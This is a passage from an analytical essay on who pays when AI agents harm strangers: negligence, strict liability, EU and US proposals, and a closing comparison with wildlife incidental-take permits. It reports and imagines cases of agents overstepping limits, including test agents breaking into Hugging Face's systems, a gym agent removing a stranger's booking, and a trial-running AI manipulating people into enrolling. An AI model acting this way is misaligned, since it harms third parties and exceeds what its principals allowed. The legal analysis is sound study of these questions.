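Several parties may have failed to take reasonable care. Herbosch would hold developers mainly responsible, because they choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of safety through their prices. But a doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate should answer for that decision. A user's responsibility should increase with their ability to make an informed choice about using the agent.

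Herbosch's longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), adds that victims differ in how much control they had. A driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle has accepted some of its risks, but a patient may not know that a hospital is using AI. The strangers in the three cases are like the patient, so there is little reason to reduce their compensation.

Suppose a court finds the developer 50% responsible for a $2,000 loss, the deployer 40% and the user 10%. Under joint and several liability, the stranger can collect the full $2,000 from the developer, which can then claim $800 from the deployer and $200 from the user. If the user has no money, the developer bears that $200 loss. In many American states, for at least some claims, each party owes only its own share, so the stranger would bear the $200 loss instead.

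The parties can also use contracts to shift the cost among themselves. Interface warns that deployers often bear too much of the cost because they have less bargaining power than developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute would make the parties jointly and severally liable, and would void contracts between businesses that shift a leading developer's liability to others.

Interface proposes shifting responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous. Its model is Britain's law on self-driving vehicles. When such a vehicle is driving itself, the person behind the wheel is generally not criminally responsible for how it drives. An insurer compensates the victim quickly and can then recover the money from the manufacturer or software developer. For AI agents, Interface suggests five levels:

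| Level | What the agent does | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks under close supervision | The user |
| 3–4 | More of its own decisions about how to do a task | Responsibility moves towards developers and integrators |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human intervention | Developers and providers |

This seems sensible for the gym booking, because Andrew had no chance to stop the agent before it removed the stranger. But users and deployers partly decide how autonomous an agent is. If switching off a confirmation step moved an agent up a level, a deployer could reduce their own responsibility by doing so. To avoid this, a court could treat the decision to remove human checks as part of the deployer's own conduct, and hold the deployer responsible if it was careless.

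### The White House and the CLAIM Act

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, shares the Trump administration's preference for existing liability law over new rules. On 9 October 2026, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

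Eastland also reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Few precedents establish who should pay for damage caused by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Negligence addresses part of this concern, since a careless developer can be liable without intending any harm.

Federal proposals also differ on how much liability developers should face. The Fulcrum describes a light-touch framework, apparently the White House's own, under which developers would not be liable for other people's misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid creating open-ended liability. If an agent harms a stranger while its user pursues a lawful goal, the user has not obviously misused it, so the protection against liability for misuse might not cover the developer.

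Two other proposals stay close to negligence. The U.S. Senate bill *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care in design. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Either could settle whether a duty of care exists, but victims would still have to prove that someone breached it.

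On 7 October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. If the Act covered lost data, the 80 people who get nothing under negligence could recover their $160,000.

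Trahan released the text as a discussion draft, so a member must formally introduce it as a bill before Congress can pass it. It appears to have gone no further by December 2026. For now, a third party harmed in the United States usually has to prove negligence unless they have a better claim.

### What reasonable care would require

A developer would have to test whether its agents harm outsiders, as well as whether they succeed at their tasks. The tests should include tasks that the agent cannot finish properly, such as booking a class that is already full, because these are the most likely to lead it to interfere with somebody else. The developer should repeat the tests when it changes the model or the agent's tools. Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

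Limiting an agent's permissions is often the easiest precaution. A booking assistant needs to be able to change its own user's bookings, but not anyone else's. A maintenance agent could be allowed to write only to its client's files unless a person approves an exception. The developer can build in these limits, but the deployer usually has to set them for a particular job, so both could be careless if the agent has more access than it needs.

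Reducing the size of a loss counts as much in the Hand formula as making it less likely. Suppose the maintenance agent copied each file before changing it, and this cut the average loss from $2,000 to $500. With safeguard A in place, the remaining 80 harms would cost strangers $40,000 a year instead of $160,000. The company would have to make the copies if that cost less than $120,000 a year, even though the agent would make just as many mistakes.

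Monitoring is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to respond to an alarm. Interface recommends logging agents' decisions and clearly indicating when an agent is acting. This would help developers find faults and help injured third parties identify whom to sue. A developer that keeps poor logs may save money at first, but it will have little evidence that it took reasonable care if a case reaches court.

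When an agent causes harm, the developer should stop the agent, preserve the logs and tell the people affected what they need to do. American tort law can require someone who created a danger to make reasonable efforts to limit continuing physical harm, even if they were not at fault. So suppose a company's agent corrupts a stranger's backup, and the company could not have prevented it. The company may still be negligent if it discovers the damage but waits a month to tell the owner, who deletes the original in the meantime.

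## Strict liability: paying for harm without fault

Under strict liability, the 80 strangers in the data-loss example would not have to prove that the company was careless, so the company would have to pay the $160,000 a year that negligence law leaves them to bear.

Compensation also doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the harm. Under an old rule about straying livestock, a farmer whose cattle get into a neighbour's field pays for the wheat they eat and the wheat they trample on the way to water. Eating the wheat is a means of getting food and trampling it is a side effect, but the neighbour loses wheat either way.

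Courts apply strict liability only in certain categories of cases, mainly those involving abnormally dangerous activities, animals, defective products and employment. AI agents do not fit neatly into any of these four categories.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had contractors build a reservoir. They failed to seal old mine shafts under the site, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under this rule, people who put their land to an unusual use by keeping something there that is likely to do damage if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes.

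The rule in Rylands v Fletcher, which imposed strict liability for water that escaped from a reservoir, may not extend to an AI agent that escapes from a test environment, though the two cases look similar. Modern English courts treat the rule as a protection for land, and in 2003 the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous uses of land. In Australia, where the gym booking took place, the High Court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

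American courts developed a broader version. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The *Restatement (Third)* requires only that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example.

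OpenAI's test is the best candidate for strict liability among the three cases, since few companies run hundreds of hacking agents with their usual refusals reduced. However, better isolation might have removed most of the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. OpenAI could make the same argument and add that nobody suffered physical harm.

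Booking gym classes and maintaining computers are neither unusual nor especially dangerous. Even hacking ability may soon be common, as Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The economist Steven Shavell has criticised the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because a dangerous activity causes more total harm when more people do it.

### Wild animals, cattle and dogs

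The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries caused by its dangerous nature, even if that animal is tame. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which chased the dog and knocked down a booth with people inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he still ordered the circus to pay damages.

Dogs are a closer comparison for most AI agents. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that the dog has an abnormally dangerous tendency, although many American states now make owners pay for a first bite. Unlike dogs, thousands of agents can share one model. If one copy takes a stranger's credentials, its developer has learned something about all of them, so a court that followed the traditional rule could hold the developer strictly liable for the next copy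 that does so. The maintenance company would be liable too, since it knows that its agent sometimes damages strangers' data.

These rules apply to animals, and a court would have to extend them to software by analogy, but they suggest a sensible limit on what the owner answers for. A forum post written after the Hugging Face breach, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes treating whatever an agent does as the deploying company's own act, even in criminal law. One commenter replied that the owner of a dog that bites should pay for the stitches, but that the law shouldn't treat the owner as having bitten anyone. That seems right, because strict liability is much easier to defend when it requires someone to pay compensation than when it makes them guilty of a crime.

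### Defective products

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries from a defective product, and six years later extended the rule to bystanders.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. But copies of an AI model are normally identical, so a tendency to damage strangers' data would usually be a flaw in the design.

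American law on design defects is often strict only in name. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter on AI policy, explains that an influential 1998 restatement of product law adopted a test that weighs risk against usefulness, much as negligence does. The plaintiff must usually prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

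For the maintenance agent, this test gives the same result as the Hand formula. An agent is defective if it lacks safeguard A, but not if it has A and lacks B. The 80 remaining victims again get nothing. They might be compensated in states where the test is whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

The rule on manufacturing defects could also penalize AI developers for setting safety goals, an effect that Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, calls a "perfection tax". Geistfeld points out that developers usually write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction for which the developer is strictly liable. Suppose one company programs its agent never to alter strangers' files and a rival gives its agent no such instruction. The careful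 company would owe compensation whenever its agent altered such a file, while the rival's victims would have to show that a better design was available.

It is also unclear whether an AI agent is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held that a chatbot app could be one, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, but the parties settled before trial. Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Product liability law generally applies to things companies sell or distribute, so it probably would not cover an internal test like OpenAI's.

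### Employers and employees

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had expressly forbidden drivers to obstruct other buses. The company was still liable because the driver had been doing its business, though in a prohibited way. An AI agent that breaks its instructions to finish a task resembles this driver.

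An employer can be liable without being at fault, but normally only if the employee was at fault. The agent's intention can therefore still matter. A court that treated OpenAI's agents as employees would find that they had entered Hugging Face's systems deliberately. In the data-loss example, it would ask whether the agent was careless when it caused the loss. That could help the 80 victims, because a company can take reasonable care in choosing safeguards and still employ a worker who carelessly deletes the wrong folder.

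But an AI agent isn't a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so courts or legislators would have to change the rule before applying it to agents. They would also need a standard for deciding whether an agent was careless. An agent could compare well with a careful human technician and badly with the best available software, or the reverse, because the two make different mistakes.

Vicarious liability also fits consumers poorly. Andrew gave the gym agent its task and it acted on his behalf, so he would count as its employer. He would have to pay for conduct he could neither predict nor supervise, while the model's developer might owe nothing.

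| Form of strict liability | Hugging Face breach | Gym booking | Data-loss example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Arguable, but the harm was not physical | No | No |
| Animals, by analogy | Yes, if OpenAI knew of the tendency | Depends on what the developer knew | Yes, since the company knows of the tendency |
| Defective product, under the usual American test | Probably not, because the test was internal | Unlikely, because the stranger lost no property | Only if the agent lacks safeguard A |
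| Vicarious liability, if agents counted as employees | OpenAI pays | Andrew pays | The company pays if the agent was careless |

### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and settles several questions that American courts have left open. It covers products that companies place on the EU market, or first put into service there, from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date one day earlier. The 1985 directive still covers older products unless somebody substantially modifies them. An update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

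Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

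- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

Including data is an important change because it no longer matters whether a wiped disk counts as physically damaged. The victim can recover the cost of restoring the files unless a free backup exists. The directive doesn't allow claims for purely financial loss or breaches of privacy.

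A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in its terms of use.

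Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how a neural network works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

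The main defence for AI developers is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. A manufacturer can also usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product's release, unless the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within its control.

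The directive would help some of the maintenance agent's victims. If 30 of the 80 lost only private files, and each lost $2,000, the manufacturer could owe $60,000. Deleting a stranger's photographs during routine maintenance seems to be an obvious malfunction, even if it happens very rarely. The other 50, who used their files for work, would have to rely on national law. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and the gym stranger could not because a place in a queue is neither property nor data.

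### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley compares an AI system to a defective toy car, for which a child's parents can sue the maker, in his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Like the AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it this session.

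The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would classify all AI systems as products. It combines claims based on carelessness with a strict liability claim, under which a developer that sold or distributed a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the bill does not define that condition. If courts interpreted it using the bill's test for careless design, which generally requires a reasonable alternative design, the strict claim would add little to the claims based on carelessness.

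The bill's definition of harm is much wider than the European one and includes financial injury, damage to reputation and emotional distress. The 80 victims could therefore claim for lost business data if they could prove a defect. They could ask a court to infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one. The bill also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer could not easily argue that they were not part of it.

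A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money. This would protect strangers from harm by a foreign developer's agent, at some cost to small businesses that use such agents. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, has a similar rule for deployers that change or misuse a system.

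### How strict liability affects the amount of activity

Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability can affect how much of an activity people do as well as how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing for accidents that care cannot prevent, so those accidents give the driver no financial reason to drive less. A driver who had to pay for every accident would make a trip only if it was worth more than the risk it created.

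Let *v* be what the maintenance company earns from a task after its own costs, including safeguards, and let *h* be the expected loss to strangers. Under negligence, a careful company performs the task whenever *v* > 0. Under strict liability, it performs the task only if:

*v* > *h*

With safeguard A in place, *h* is $160,000 divided by 10 million tasks, or 1.6 cents. Tasks worth less than that would stop. Suppose that one million of the tasks earn the company a cent each:

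| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company perform these tasks? | Yes | No |
| Company's gain | $10,000 | $0 |
| Strangers' expected loss | $16,000 | $0 |
| Combined result | −$6,000 | $0 |

The company would buy safeguard A but not B under either rule, because A would still cost less than the compensation it avoided and B would still cost more. The choice of rule would change only the amount of activity and who bears the remaining loss.

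This effect may be small for a single company. If most tasks are worth a dollar, adding 1.6 cents to the cost of each will hardly reduce the number done. The effect would be larger for agents that do huge numbers of nearly worthless tasks, such as checking a website for changes every few seconds, because each costs almost nothing.

Strict liability also weakens victims' incentive to protect themselves, because people who know they will be compensated have less reason to keep backups. The usual response is to reduce the payment when victims were themselves careless, which the European directive allows.

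### The case for making developers pay

Gabriel Weil has made the most sustained argument for applying strict liability to advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he explains that courts in negligence cases usually ask narrow questions. If he hits a pedestrian with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs all the standard tests will probably escape liability even if its engineers know that the tests and safeguards are inadequate. Weil thinks waiting may sometimes be the responsible decision, and that developers are more likely to wait if they have to pay for whatever goes wrong.

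Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it careless to do something at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer for the release of a very dangerous model, but it's less persuasive for the one-cent maintenance tasks. Courts are unlikely to call each of those tasks careless, so Shavell's argument still applies to them.

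In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for strict liability, on the grounds that even good safeguards on a capable model will leave some risk to other people's systems, just as precautions with dynamite leave some risk. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the whole loss. Under strict liability, a judge would no longer have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care required. Paul Ohm also recommended strict liability when he testified to the Senate about the breach.

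Strict liability can also be defended on grounds of fairness. *Just Strict Liability* argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines cannot give, so somebody who replaces a human worker with a machine has chosen to withhold it and should pay for the resulting harm, even if the choice was reasonable. This argument seems strong where a nurse or a journalist would have used judgement, and weaker where one script has replaced another. A simpler fairness argument may be enough for the maintenance company, since it keeps the savings from using an agent and the 80 strangers get none of them.

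### Misuse and benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they capture only part of the benefit. Suppose a maintenance task earns the company one cent, costs strangers 1.6 cents on average, and gives other internet users two cents' worth of protection by fixing a security flaw. The task is worth doing because its total benefit of three cents exceeds the harm. But a company under strict liability would stop doing it, because it would pay an average of 1.6 cents in damages to earn one cent.

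Shavell and Weil would deal with this by subsidising the benefit. But Ramakrishnan doubts that a general subsidy would work, because a developer would still have a reason to suppress any particular behaviour that might lead to a claim. A developer might make its model refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine, for example, because a few users could harm themselves with the answer. Only a subsidy for giving that answer in the right circumstances would help, and no government is likely to design thousands of such subsidies.

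The objection is most serious when the same behaviour helps some people and harms others. It is weaker when an agent deletes a stranger's files, because liability would then discourage behaviour that helps nobody. Liability could still reduce the number of useful tasks agents do, but at 1.6 cents a task the reduction seems tolerable.

Misuse raises a related problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Making the developer pay for the theft just because the model's teaching helped would be absurd. Weil's proposal largely avoids this by covering only abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. An agent that can attack a power grid may qualify, but it is less clear whether one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code should.

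A legislature could instead make developers strictly liable for harm their agents do to strangers while carrying out lawful tasks, and leave misuse to negligence law. That would cover all three cases here without making anyone strictly liable for harm that follows from a good programming lesson. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) likewise argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI harms need different rules.

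### What courts will do, and the limit to physical harm

Ryan Calo is probably right in predicting that courts will not impose strict liability on useful AI. His prediction is less convincing as a reason to reject strict liability, because builders need blasting to dig tunnels and still pay for the windows it breaks. It does suggest that supporters of strict liability should put more effort into persuading legislators than judges.

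Porcaro concedes that strict liability for dangerous activities has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. He thinks courts might extend the rule, particularly when an attack on a computer has physical effects, and that state legislatures could adopt it. Removing the limit to injury and property damage would expose developers to the mass claims for lost income that courts already try to avoid in negligence cases. The European approach, which adds the cost of restoring data but not general financial loss, seems a reasonable compromise, though it would be fairer if it also covered small businesses.

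Ramakrishnan proposes filling part of this gap with negligence law. Developers would have a duty to take care that their agents do not cause financial harm through acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. The proposal would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents acted deliberately, but not an accidental loss of data. It would therefore restore the distinction between intended and incidental harm that strict liability removes.

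### Proof, secrecy and contracts

Strict liability spares victims the expense of proving carelessness. Ramakrishnan would get much the same result within negligence law by letting a jury infer carelessness whenever a model clearly malfunctions, or even by making the developer prove that it was careful. These changes would help a victim who cannot find out what the developer did, but not the 80 victims of the maintenance company, which can prove its care by producing the invoice for safeguard A and the calculation for B.

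Negligence cases usefully expose a company's decisions, because plaintiffs have to look for mistakes. But negligence, like recklessness, can give a company a reason not to investigate its own products. A commenter on the forum proposal argued that no-fault liability removes this reason. Ramakrishnan thinks it would do so only partly, because evidence of bad conduct would still lead juries to award higher damages.

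Ball thinks contracts are a better way to share ordinary risks. AI systems could negotiate terms for each use of an agent, including compensation for third parties, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits. One of the newsletter's readers replied that the main dispute is about strangers who have no contract with the developer. The terms they would accept depend on what the law would give them without a contract. A company has little reason to promise a stranger $2,000 if the stranger could not have sued for it.

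### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, so liability gives it little reason to prevent losses beyond that point. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles this problem worse than negligence does, and gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the table shows the costs, in millions of dollars, if it cares only about its expected losses.

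| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total under strict liability | Expected total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive programme would serve society best, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Under negligence, a developer that met the required standard would owe nothing. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million to comply, which is less than $60 million, so negligence would work better than strict liability. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and the developer would again choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Neither rule would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme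 when the possible harm is 40 times what the company owns.

Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, for incidents that reveal a risk of something much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot find enough volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that deceives people in this way might do far greater harm elsewhere. The company would therefore pay for part of that risk as well as for the injuries.

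The share depends on how many such warnings occur for each catastrophe. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer cannot pay $195 billion of the loss. If there were 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, an extra $195 million for each would cover this. If there were only 10, each would require $19.5 billion, nearly four times what the developer owns. Weil accepts that the method fails if warnings are rare, and would then consider requiring official approval before release.

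The Hugging Face breach is the kind of incident he has in mind, since the agents took much less than they might have. Compensation would be the same if they had damaged the servers by accident, but the deliberate break-in would matter here because an agent that breaks into systems to reach its goal suggests a greater danger than a clumsy one.

American courts would struggle to make such awards. They normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, so Weil's proposal would require a change in the law. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. An earlier decision, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), lets courts give some weight to harm that could have happened but did not. Even so, a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never occurred, and the best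 evidence would often be the developer's own research. A developer that faced an extra $195 million might avoid doing that research, which would bring back the problem of deliberate ignorance.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make leading developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or crippled infrastructure, which they are least likely to be able to pay for. It would leave out smaller harms, such as the loss of 80 people's data, for which strict liability would work best.

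### The means to pay and the ability to trace harm

Under strict liability, a developer would choose its own safeguards. It could test its agents more, restrict their access, make backups, avoid certain tasks, or pay for the damage if that was cheaper. The developer, rather than a regulator, would have to work out which safeguards were worth buying, and it would bear the cost of getting this wrong.

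The maintenance company would need enough money to pay claims. If the remaining harms were independent of one another, it would cause between about 62 and 98 of them in most years, and a reserve of $200,000 would nearly always be enough. But agents that share a model can fail together. One faulty update that damaged 5,000 strangers' data in an afternoon would cost the company $10 million. A legislature that adopted strict liability would therefore need to require reserves or insurance, because otherwise a company could keep the profits from good years and go bankrupt in a bad one.

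Someone must also be able to trace the harm to a particular agent. A stranger who finds a folder missing may suspect a virus, a colleague or a failing disk. Even Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken in. Developers could give each agent an identifier that other systems can record, keep logs of what it changed, and provide a contact address where strangers can ask whether an agent was involved. For a $2,000 loss, a simple claims form would be more useful than the right to sue.

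But a developer that had to pay for every harm traced to its agents would have a financial reason to make tracing difficult. Strict liability needs a rule against this. European law, for example, presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. A court could go further and presume that an agent caused the damage if its developer cannot produce the logs and other records show that the agent was active on the system at the time.

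## Incidental take permits in wildlife law

Strict liability lets a company go on causing harm as long as it pays for the damage. American wildlife law instead requires permission in advance for some harm to protected animals. For example, a wind project in Ohio got a permit that allowed its turbines to kill up to 130 endangered bats, provided that the company slowed the turbines on certain nights and preserved land for other bats.

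In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted a reading of the Endangered Species Act under which accidentally killing a protected animal is not illegal, so hardly anyone would need an incidental take permit. States and environmental groups have challenged the change in court, and the future of the permit system is uncertain. Permits that the government issued earlier remain in force.

### The ban on take

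The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal. Hunters have long used the word for killing or capturing wild animals, but the Act defines it more broadly, as "to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect", or to attempt any of these. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service enforces the ban for most land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones.

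The agencies can extend the ban to threatened species, which are in less immediate danger of extinction. The Fish and Wildlife Service used to have the option of covering newly listed threatened species with a single blanket rule. It removed that option in July 2026, according to *Recent Protected Wildlife Developments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Hart.

A criminal conviction under the Act can bring a year in prison. It requires a knowing violation, but the defendant doesn't have to know what species he is harming. In 1995 Chad McKittrick shot a wolf in Montana and said he had mistaken it for a dog. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had known he was shooting an animal. The Act also provides a small civil penalty for people who break it unknowingly.

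Private groups can ask a court to stop an activity before it harms anything. In 2009 a federal judge ruled on the Beech Ridge wind farm, which was being built in a part of West Virginia where endangered Indiana bats spend the winter in caves. The company did not want to kill bats, but the judge found it a "virtual certainty" that the turbines would. He let the company finish the 40 turbines it had started, but until it got a permit, it could run them only in winter, while the bats were hibernating.

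### Habitat destruction and *Sweet Home*

Shooting an owl is clearly take, but it is less clear whether cutting down the forest where the owl nests is also take. In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined "harm" to include damage to habitat. In 1981 it narrowed the definition to include such damage only if it actually killed or injured wildlife, for instance by preventing animals from feeding or breeding.

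Landowners and timber workers challenged the definition because protecting the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker had restricted logging. Property-rights advocates complained that the rule made private owners share the government's responsibility for protecting species (Ginsberg, 1995, *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon*).

The Supreme Court upheld the definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995) by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that, in ordinary English, harming an animal can include destroying the habitat it needs to survive, and that Congress had meant the Act to protect ecosystems as well as individual animals. He added that Congress had created permits in 1982 for take that is not the purpose of an activity, and that nobody would need these permits if only deliberate take were illegal. Under the challengers'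 reading, he noted, draining a pond would not count as take even if the person doing it knew it would make a species extinct.

Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent began with the old meaning of "take". The other verbs in the definition describe things people do deliberately to particular animals, and he argued that "harm" should be read the same way. Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by restricting federal projects and letting the government buy land. He also thought the majority's reading was unfair to the ordinary farmer who "finds his land conscripted to national zoological use".

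Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority on the understanding that the ban covered only foreseeable injury to actual animals. She thought a lower court had read the ban too broadly in a case about the palila, a Hawaiian bird. The state kept wild sheep for hunters, and the sheep ate the seedlings of trees the birds needed. In her view, the loss of the seedlings merely stopped new forest from growing where no palila yet lived.

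### How to get a permit

Before 1982, a landowner who expected a project to harm an endangered animal had to abandon the project or risk breaking the law, because the Endangered Species Act allowed permits only for purposes such as research and breeding. On San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, developers wanted to build on the habitat of the endangered mission blue butterfly. They agreed with local governments and conservationists to leave most of the mountain undeveloped and to fund its care through an annual charge on the new homes. Congress used this agreement as a model when it created permits for take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of," a lawful activity. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued the first one, for San Bruno Mountain, in 1983.

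An applicant starts by writing a conservation plan, which has to set out:

- the likely impact of the take
- the steps the applicant will take to minimise and mitigate that impact, and the money available for them
- the alternatives the applicant considered, and the reasons for rejecting them
- any other measures the agency requires.

Minimising means harming fewer animals, for example by felling trees outside the breeding season. Mitigating means making up for the remaining harm, usually by protecting or restoring habitat elsewhere.

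The agency then publishes the application, gives the public at least 30 days to comment, and reviews the project's environmental effects. It must issue the permit if it finds that:

1. the take will be incidental
2. the applicant will minimise and mitigate the impact to the maximum extent practicable
3. the applicant will ensure adequate funding for the plan
4. the take will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild
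5. the applicant will carry out any other measures the agency requires.

Courts enforce the funding condition. In 2006 a federal judge stopped San Diego from using its permit for several species that live in seasonal pools, partly because the city was counting on money that voters might never approve.

The fourth condition concerns the whole species, so a permit can allow many deaths in a large population but might not allow even one in a species with only a few dozen animals left.

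### Permission to kill 130 bats

Buckeye Wind planned up to 100 turbines in Champaign County, Ohio, where Indiana bats live in summer. It estimated that the turbines would kill 5.2 of the bats a year, or 26 in five years and 130 over 25 years of operation. The Fish and Wildlife Service issued a permit in 2013 with those numbers as limits.

To minimise the deaths, Buckeye agreed to avoid the best bat habitat when placing its turbines. On nights when bats were active, it would also keep the blades nearly still until the wind reached a set speed. Bats fly mostly in light winds, when turbines produce little electricity, so this can save many bats without losing much electricity. To mitigate the remaining deaths, the company would preserve 217 acres of habitat near a place where the bats hibernate.

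A group of local residents sued, arguing that the company had to prevent as many bat deaths as it practicably could before using new habitat to make up for the rest. They said it could save more bats by waiting for stronger winds. The Service replied that minimisation and mitigation count together, so an applicant that fully offsets the effect on the species has done enough, even if it could do more.

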